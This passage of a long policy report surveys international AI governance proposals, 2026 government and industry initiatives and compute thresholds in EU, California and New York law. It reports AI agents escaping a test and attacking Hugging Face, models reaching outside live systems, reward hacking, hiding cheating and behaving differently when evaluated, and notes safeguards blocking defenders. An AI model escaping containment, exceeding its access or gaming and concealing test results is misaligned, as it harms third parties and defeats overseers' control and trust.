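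The Frontier AI Collaborative would distribute AI to countries that lack it, which creates a similar tension. Access could be a reward for joining a safety regime, but if the most powerful models are general-purpose, a model that helps a country design medicines may also help someone there design a weapon. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests excluding states that are likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, which would reduce the danger but also mean that fewer countries benefit.

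### A body that could stop development

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, proposes a treaty system that combines all these functions. States would first sign a framework convention that set out shared aims and principles and established a regular conference of the parties. They would then negotiate separate protocols with specific duties. The paper lists nine possible protocols, on subjects including benefit-sharing, concentration of power and military use, and gives priority to one on public safety.

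The UN's climate convention works this way. Singapore has since proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, as Garekar reported in September 2026 in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Under a framework convention, a state that objects to sharing AI profits can still join the safety protocol. But a state can also sign the convention, take the credit, and never accept a protocol. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas acknowledge that a convention on AI could also be too broad. They advise listing the possible protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them.

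CIGI's safety protocol would have five institutions. A political council would decide how much risk is acceptable, and a scientific commission would estimate the risk of any new kind of model that a company wants to train. If the risk is negligible, no international rule applies. If it is manageable, the company needs a licence, which a national body can issue under standards written by an international agency. If it is higher but still tolerable, only a joint international laboratory may build the model. If it is unacceptable, nobody may build it until safety methods improve. An adjudicator would settle disputes between states.

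The number of prohibited models would therefore depend on how the technology developed. National rules would cover most systems if capabilities advanced slowly and control methods improved, but even the joint laboratory would refrain from building some models if capabilities advanced quickly without reliable control.

The design depends on risk estimates that scientists cannot yet make well. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare the task with nuclear power, where plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Nuclear engineers can estimate this chance partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no similar record exists for a model that might help to start a pandemic. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose producing a range of reasonable estimates and acting on the most cautious, which would give developers a reason to improve the science. The people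 who choose which estimates are reasonable would also have a great deal of power.

The paper does not specify a voting rule for the council. Unanimity would let one country block a halt, while a simple majority could stop a project that a member had spent billions on. Gutierrez's proposal, also in Maas and Villalobos's review, at least addresses the problem by requiring a supermajority.

Scholefield and colleagues would give the decision to technical bodies instead. Their conditional AI safety treaty would require AI safety institutes to evaluate any model whose training computation exceeds a set level. The institutes would do this during development, with access to the model's internal workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty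 would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike CIGI's protocol, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

Building on existing institutes would save time, but each institute belongs to a government. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that security rules may allow an institute to test only models developed in its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. In practice, American and Chinese institutes would probably each clear their own country's models. The treaty needs both countries to be effective, and each would have to trust its rival's test results.

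*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter draft that starts from prohibition. It sets limits in computational operations because these are relatively easy to define and measure. It would forbid further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. The draft says that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, and it is meant to prevent large modifications to them.

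### What would take the place of uranium?

Supporters of a restrictive body usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It writes safeguards standards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Its members pay assessed contributions and meet at an annual conference, and a 35-member Board of Governors oversees its work between conferences. According to Belfield, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. Belfield would have an AI agency combine promotion and control in the same way, because countries are more likely to admit inspectors if membership also brings them technology.

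The IAEA depends on treaties for much of its authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains the political and legal commitments, while the agency checks whether states keep them. Without a similar treaty, an "IAEA for AI" would have no agreed limit for its inspectors to check against.

Those inspections rely on the fact that a bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A country declares how much it has, and inspectors can measure the material to check the declaration. The comparison with AI therefore depends on finding an ingredient that inspectors could measure in the same way.

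Advanced chips are the leading candidate for international control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips, like nuclear material, have both civilian and military uses, are expensive, come in countable quantities and pass through a concentrated supply chain. Chips may be even easier to control than nuclear material because their supply chain is more concentrated. According to Belfield, each item on an international group's nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He compares a training run to uranium enrichment because both are long, expensive industrial processes that an outsider can detect and interrupt.

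The analogy with nuclear material weakens once training ends, because the product is a file of weights that people can copy without limit. A theft of plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the inventory, but a thief can copy weights without removing the original file or any of the chips that inspectors track.

Better algorithms would gradually make inspections of data centres less effective. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in four years, and an inspector watching only the largest data centres would miss it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that controlling chips alone would let progress continue through data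 and algorithms, and considers how governments could verify limits on some kinds of research. Inspectors would then have to monitor researchers and their ideas, a much larger task than counting chips.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. Uranium inspectors do not face this problem, because a sample's composition does not change when it is inspected.

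Tracking chips is thus a fairly good substitute for tracking uranium if the aim is to find out who is training a very large new model. It reveals much less about what a finished model can do or who has a copy. An agency could monitor training with methods borrowed from the IAEA, but to monitor finished models it would need evaluations that are still unreliable.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation of why the Baruch Plan failed and the NPT succeeded. The Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan as an attempt to preserve an American lead. By the time of the NPT, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further. If this is right, the United States and China may not accept a strong AI agency until each believes that restraint serves its own interests.

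The NPT also offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology. Maas and Villalobos describe an argument by Stafford and Trager that a similar exchange could work for AI when one country is far ahead. The other countries would get the technology, and the leader would keep its lead. This might attract a country with no prospect of building a frontier model, but it offers less to a close rival that expects to catch up.

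Belfield answers three common objections to the comparison. The first is that governments do not agree on AI's dangers as they did on nuclear ones. He replies that evaluations will supply the evidence. Tests have since led some developers to add safeguards, but governments still have not agreed on thresholds for danger. The second objection is that AI is intangible software, and he replies that training it requires enormous physical facilities. That is true, but it does not help control copied weights. The third is that the IAEA has failed, and he replies that most assessments find it has succeeded in building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations.

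Advocates continue to call for such an agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a proposal by Robinson that the UN convene one and that the United States and China hold talks to establish an initial version by 2028. The paper adds that a workable design must specify what inspectors would verify, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response would escalate.

### Slowness, politics and sovereignty

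The IAEA gained its powers slowly. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, four years after its founding, and gained its strongest inspection powers only through the Additional Protocol of 1997. Belfield treats this gradual growth as an example to follow, since early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors and states accepted more as trust grew. This history suggests that an agency can become strong, but it does not show that one can do so within a few years.

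Chesterman and Hall would start without the United States and China if necessary, to save time and prevent either country from blocking the process. Other countries could agree on testing methods this way, but they could not stop a dangerous training run in California or Beijing. Scholefield and colleagues therefore insist that their treaty include both countries, which means it has to wait until both are willing to join.

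Every design risks being politicised, including the scientific panel. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* recommends a clear separation between the experts and the officials who act on their findings, with wide geographical representation at the top and a majority of scientists in the working groups, though it notes that broad representation may make consensus harder to reach. A club of like-minded countries would decide faster but might find it harder to bring in other countries later, particularly if those countries suspected, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that the rules were meant to keep them behind.

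The loss of sovereignty is most serious when an international body can inspect or prohibit AI development. Governments fear that inspectors will expose secrets to an adversary, or that rivals will cheat while they themselves comply. Researchers have therefore proposed less intrusive methods, such as leaving inspection to domestic regulators or monitoring data centres remotely. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add the principle that joint action should limit sovereignty only as far as its aims require. Such measures make it easier for governments to join, but an order to stop training would still override a national decision about a technology that governments regard as a source of economic and military power.

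Some critics would reject a strong agency even if states agreed to create one. Jeremy Howard argues that centralised control over frontier models would mainly benefit the companies that already have them and the criminals willing to steal them. Others doubt that states will agree. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, expect different groups of countries to join different initiatives, starting with nonbinding agreements and shared norms and perhaps adding treaties later. This approach requires the least commitment from governments, but in the meantime any decision to halt a dangerous model remains with the developer and the country where it operates.

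## What did governments and companies propose in 2026, and who stayed out?

In 2026 heads of government and company executives took up several ideas that researchers had been developing. They proposed a forum led by the United States, a standards body linked to the UN, a self-regulator run by AI companies, and an agreement within the G20, a group of large economies. None of these proposals binds developers yet. The United States and China did not sign the most detailed government proposal, but they agreed to set up a channel between themselves for handling serious AI incidents.

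### The agent incidents

Much of the urgency came from a test that went wrong. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack and counted roughly 17,600 separate actions in five days, or more than two a minute on average.

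Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, which it had reported to the police before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had carried out the attack. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Other tests had gone wrong in similar ways. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had played a part in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' live systems during tests. Because two competing developers had much the same problem, it is harder to blame one careless team.

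In August, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its explanations include reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, and difficult tasks that left the agents no safe exit. It also examines how far the company's safeguards covered its internal evaluations. Filters on a public chatbot could not have prevented this breach because no customer was involved, and a rule that applied only from release would have come too late.

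Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend against the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. The team turned to an open model from China, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Delangue has an interest in this account because his company depends on open models. It still shows a difficulty with writing a strict international rule on cyber content, since a defender's request can look very much like an attacker's.

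On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called warnings about AI's risks irresponsible and said that talk of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". President Donald Trump dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

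### A forum led by Washington

Altman had made his proposal before the public knew of the Hugging Face breach. In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, he called for an international forum led by the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others that would set accepted standards and publish impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. It would also make the technology available to the countries and companies that took part and followed the rules.

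The last of these functions is meant to support the others by giving countries a reason to accept common standards, since members would get access to the best models. Countries without nuclear weapons similarly accepted inspections partly in return for civilian nuclear technology. Altman cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as precedents. He also wrote that the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race.

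Altman did not explain how the forum would check whether developers were following its rules, and outsiders can rarely examine the data centres where frontier models are trained. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, advised the G7 to accept the industry's offer of help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Amodei has argued for more detailed rules for companies, set by a body more like the US Federal Aviation Administration.

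The other weakness is that Washington could cut off the promised technology with a single order. In June the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly withdrew both. It restored Fable 5 about the time Altman's article appeared. A foreign government considering joining a US-led forum would have noticed this risk. Access would be a much better incentive if the forum's founding agreement limited the host country's power to withdraw it.

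OpenAI made further proposals on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It mainly proposes a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier models complement each other, and a set of common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents, so that governments can act together. OpenAI wants the United States to lead the work through existing organisations, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the network of institutes. The standards would cover "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

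The plan is more practical than the July article because it starts from existing institutions. But OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher among its goals, so it is asking governments to write standards for a technology it is trying to create. This work gives it useful knowledge and an obvious interest in what the standards permit.

On 30 November the company went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI. They argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and offer a starting point for shared safety standards. Most of the year's proposals concerned how developers should test and report on their models. A limit on capability would eventually require a developer not to build a model it could build, which is much closer to the prohibitions in the stricter treaty drafts.

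### A self-regulator for the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a body of their own. The idea came from Hassabis, who in July asked the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before their release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because such testing needs expensive computing power and well-paid experts.

The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft presidential order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were forming a group without the government and were aiming for a launch in late 2026 or early 2027. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release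 and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The reports do not describe any enforcement powers.

The new authority would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses its business with the public. An AI company that left a purely voluntary authority would lose some reputation but could keep selling its models. Without federal backing, the new authority would therefore have FINRA's structure but lack the main reason brokers obey FINRA.

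The plan has drawn two kinds of criticism. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objects to letting the largest companies decide what the guardrails are and who helps write them, not to guardrails themselves. Cohere competes with these companies, but his complaint is reasonable given the plan as reported, because three firms would design the tests, and smaller firms and developers of open-weight models would have to accept the tests or ignore them.

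Still, the authority may have more international influence than its American origins suggest. People in most countries use the three companies' models, so a common testing procedure would affect those users without any treaty. If the authority starts on time, it could also have working standards before any of the government proposals produces them.

### The call by 21 countries

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was the most detailed government proposal, though most of the countries behind it do not host the leading developers. Finland's president published it on 21 September, and the Dutch government published it the next day. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, as did the European Commission. The signatories include Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, who is listed first, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz, the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, and the prime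 ministers of Australia, Singapore, Spain and the Netherlands. The signatories cite the summer's incidents as a reason to act.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, sets out what they asked of three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before a model's release. Qualified outside experts should get enough access to judge the risks.
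- National governments and regional organisations should work out shared standards together and tell one another about serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body. It would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

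The proposed body might check compliance itself, which would give it more power in that respect than the civil aviation agency. But it would have much less power than the bodies in the stricter treaty designs. It would convene a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the call does not require states to stop the model. The signatories also asked UN members only to "consider" creating the body.

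Mandatory testing before release is the firmest demand in the text, but it would only partly address the events that prompted it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a pre-release test. Unless a testing rule also governed how developers isolate and monitor models during tests, it could make such escapes more frequent by requiring more tests of dangerous skills. The demand is better suited to other risks, such as a finished model that could help a novice make a weapon.

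The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questions whether global rules can work without those two governments. But not signing does not always mean opposition. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement himself, and France had arranged a Security Council meeting on the subject. The signatories also have some power, since they include the European Commission and EU rules already apply to foreign developers.

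The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) followed in November. Government.nl published the text, and Canada published it as a *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration opens with the economic and scientific benefits of AI and states an ambition to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". It then acknowledges that frontier models carry risks across borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. The September call also opened with the benefits, but moved much sooner to the dangers. The change of emphasis may make the subject easier to approach for governments that see AI mainly as a source of growth.

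### The Security Council briefing

France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a meeting on 23 September, during the week when world leaders gather at the UN. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel.

Bengio told the ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. He also called for licensing of frontier AI. He was most critical of the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, arguing that the companies had chosen to race and could choose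 to slow down.

Altman partly conceded the point, telling the Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. This weakens the strongest version of the companies' argument, that no developer can slow down until all of them do. It does not prove that all of them could stop together, and one company's pause might do little good if a less careful rival took the lead. Altman also accepted that the most important decisions should not belong to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

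Amodei suggested working up from easy agreements to difficult ones. Countries would start with rules that nobody opposes, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global system for warning of incidents. Most states have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, which makes the first step easy to agree on but limits its value. It would still give inspectors and diplomats a narrow, uncontroversial case on which to develop verification methods.

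Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that people must keep control of AI, but warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American export controls on chips, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Delangue told the Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

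The Council can impose binding duties on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. Agreeing on a rule would therefore be much harder than agreeing on a briefing.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump and his officials have presented the American position differently. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and said China held the same position. He named the Department of Justice as the American guardrail. On this view, existing law can punish those who do harm, and new international rules to prevent it are unnecessary.

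Meanwhile his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI.

Xi said at the White House that development should keep AI "always under human control". This was close to the language Bengio and Pakistan's minister had used at the Security Council, and it let China appear more cooperative than the United States. It committed China to very little, since a government can favour human control and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Xi was also seeking looser American controls on chips.

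At their summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A White House fact sheet announced the channel, and both governments confirmed it. The fact sheet also announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting due by November. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, although the summit brought no major breakthrough.

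The comparison with the hotline is only partly helpful. During a nuclear crisis each side knew what it feared, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which AI incidents would call for a message or what the message would contain. A government may also learn of an incident late. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents were attacking it, and one government could hardly have warned another until someone found out.

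China also launched its own coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July. A month earlier, the plans still lacked an agreed method of funding and decision-making. WAICO had 29 member countries at launch, including Pakistan as a founding member, but no major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. WAICO is the closest existing rival to Altman's forum. Both offer access to technology, but Altman would make access conditional on following safety standards, while China gives priority to sharing.

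### Manchester and Dumfries House

Britain hopes to get further with the G20, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might be approaching the point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. The UK's AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks in a letter. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails, which the UK Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

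1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

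The second and third guardrails resemble demands in the 21-country call, and a committee could turn both into testable requirements fairly soon. The first and fourth are much harder to make testable. Researchers do not yet know how to show that a very capable model will do what people want, so a government could sign the first guardrail in good faith without knowing how any developer would meet it. The fourth covers everything from medical research to crime, and governments will disagree about who the bad actors are.

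The G20 is a good venue for Burnham's plan because it includes all six large powers that did not sign the September call and is small enough for leaders to negotiate in person. However, it cannot bind its members and works by consensus, so either the United States or China could reduce the compact to a statement of good intentions. The British government has some technical help to offer in return for cooperation. It has opened the institute's expertise to other countries and offered companies independent evaluations of their models.

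Burnham's office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. As of 30 November, the institute had not yet published them, so the compact's guardrails had no published tests, thresholds or deadlines.

The Dumfries House Principles, which followed on 4 December, do not try to fill that gap. King Charles had gathered AI leaders, including Huang and Hassabis, at a Scottish estate in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions of international affairs, then developed the ten principles in confidential talks. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

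The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call for prudence at the frontier. They also call for people to remain accountable where the stakes are highest and for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). Other principles concern work, education, the environment and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. The foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

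Nvidia and Anthropic both took part, although their chief executives had disagreed in public about the dangers of AI only days before the September meeting. This was probably possible because "prudence at the frontier" commits neither company to a particular pace. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said that engineers now had to turn them into practice. The tasks he named, deciding who is accountable at each stage and testing, verifying and monitoring systems, make up most of a safety standard.

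### A US-led club or a universal body

| Proposal or agreement | What it would do | Who is in it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum (July) | Set standards, analyse risks, share technology with members that comply | Governments, experts and others, led by the United States | Proposal |
| WAICO (July) | Share AI among members | 29 countries at launch, led by China | Launched |
| OpenAI's standards plan (September) | Link national and international standards; common measurements and incident reports | The United States and partner countries | Proposal |
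| 21-country call (September) | Require testing before release; perhaps create a body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states | Potentially all UN members | Signed statement without binding force |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (September) | Set testing and reporting standards; certify auditors | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Launch planned by early 2027 |
| US–China dialogue and channel (September) | Discuss risks; communicate about incidents | The United States and China | Agreed by both governments |
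| Manchester Compact (November) | Commit countries to four guardrails | G20 members | British proposal for 2027 |
| Dumfries House Principles (December) | Guide the choices of companies and governments | Companies, public figures and academics | Published; voluntary |

Altman's forum and the body in the 21-country call differ on who should write the rules. The case for a club led by the United States rests on its control over the companies that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and Washington showed in June that it can make a developer withdraw a model within days. No UN body has comparable power. A small group could also agree on tests and revise them quickly, using experts at CAISI and its partner institutes, without waiting for states that have never tested a frontier model to approve them.

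Supporters of a universal body can reply that countries outside the club would face the same dangers but have no say in the rules. States are also more likely to admit inspectors, report their own failures and accept unwelcome findings if they helped design the system. Countries outside the club could see safety standards written in Washington as chip export controls under another name, as Pakistan's minister feared.

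Chinese open-weight models also reduce what a club can offer. Under the nuclear bargain, countries that refused inspections had few other suppliers of the technology. But a country that rejects the terms of a US-led forum can download a capable Chinese model, as Hugging Face did when it could not get help from American models. Access to the best models would still be attractive, but the threat of exclusion is weaker than Altman's comparison with the IAEA implies.

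The more immediate difficulty for a universal body is that the American president has publicly rejected the idea. The UN could create an agency without American support, and that agency might produce good standards and help poorer countries test models. But it could not verify what happens in American data centres unless the US government gave it access. The president has not offered to lead a club either. Both designs currently depend on a decision that the US government has shown little sign of making.

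Which design is better depends partly on which danger comes first. A club would probably be enough for failures like those of mid-2026, because the agents came from a few American companies. The United States could even require better containment during tests alone, through domestic law. If the danger is a capable model that anyone can download, a club without China would leave out many of the relevant developers, and its standards would only partly protect its members. This danger grows as open-weight models improve, so a club would need to admit China, or at least reach a working arrangement with it, fairly early.

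Incident reporting is the most likely area of agreement between the two approaches. It appears in OpenAI's plan, the 21-country call, the companies' planned authority and the British guardrails, and it is the purpose of the US–China channel. It does not require any country to admit inspectors or give up a model. But a shared system needs a shared definition of an incident, and the Hugging Face breach shows why the choice of definition matters. The agents took thousands of unauthorised actions against a real company, yet the immediate damage was limited. A definition based on loss of control would have covered the breach, but one based on the harm done might not have.

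## Which models would the standards cover?

A safety standard needs a scope threshold, above which a model or its developer falls under the rules. The European Union, California and New York all base theirs mainly on training computation, measured in FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues describe such a threshold as an initial filter. It picks out the models that deserve a closer look, but a model above the threshold may be harmless.

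Regulators chose computation as the criterion because using more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when it reserves the chips. Developers can't test for dangerous abilities until a model exists.

### Estimating training computation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies each of its parameters, or weights, by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. Six operations per parameter per token gives the usual estimate:

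C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in California and New York.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P should be the number used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow a developer to calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training the example model would take about twelve weeks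 on 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common training chip, running at half their peak speed.

Either method is acceptable if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. So a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The developer also has to know which computation to count. Under the guidelines, it includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. If it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose answers it used as training data. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals under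 the two sets of rules.

### The lines in law

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation line | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size test | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | The same as California's |
| Position in 2026 | July amendments left the line unchanged | In force; first yearly review due by January 2027 | Amended in March; takes effect in January 2027 |

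The EU also has a lower compute threshold. The Commission normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the category, whatever its size. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties.

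The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which may be before training begins. The developer can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

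*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the guidelines cover a model used only internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, sets out a two-part test. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product would not have these additional duties.

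As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, it also covered models trained on a larger model's output at a cost of more than $5 million. An amendment later replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version also follows California on which models it covers. The amendment gave developers a single definition for both states, but it removed the test that would have covered a well-funded laboratory without revenue.

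### Developers who modify another company's model

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. In the EU, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

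The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. The rule therefore exempts both a small firm that teaches a model its product catalogue and someone who trains away a model's refusals with little computation. Removing refusals may matter more for safety than a much larger run that improves the model's French.

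California appears to reach a similar result in a different way, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the definition.

### How many models each line catches

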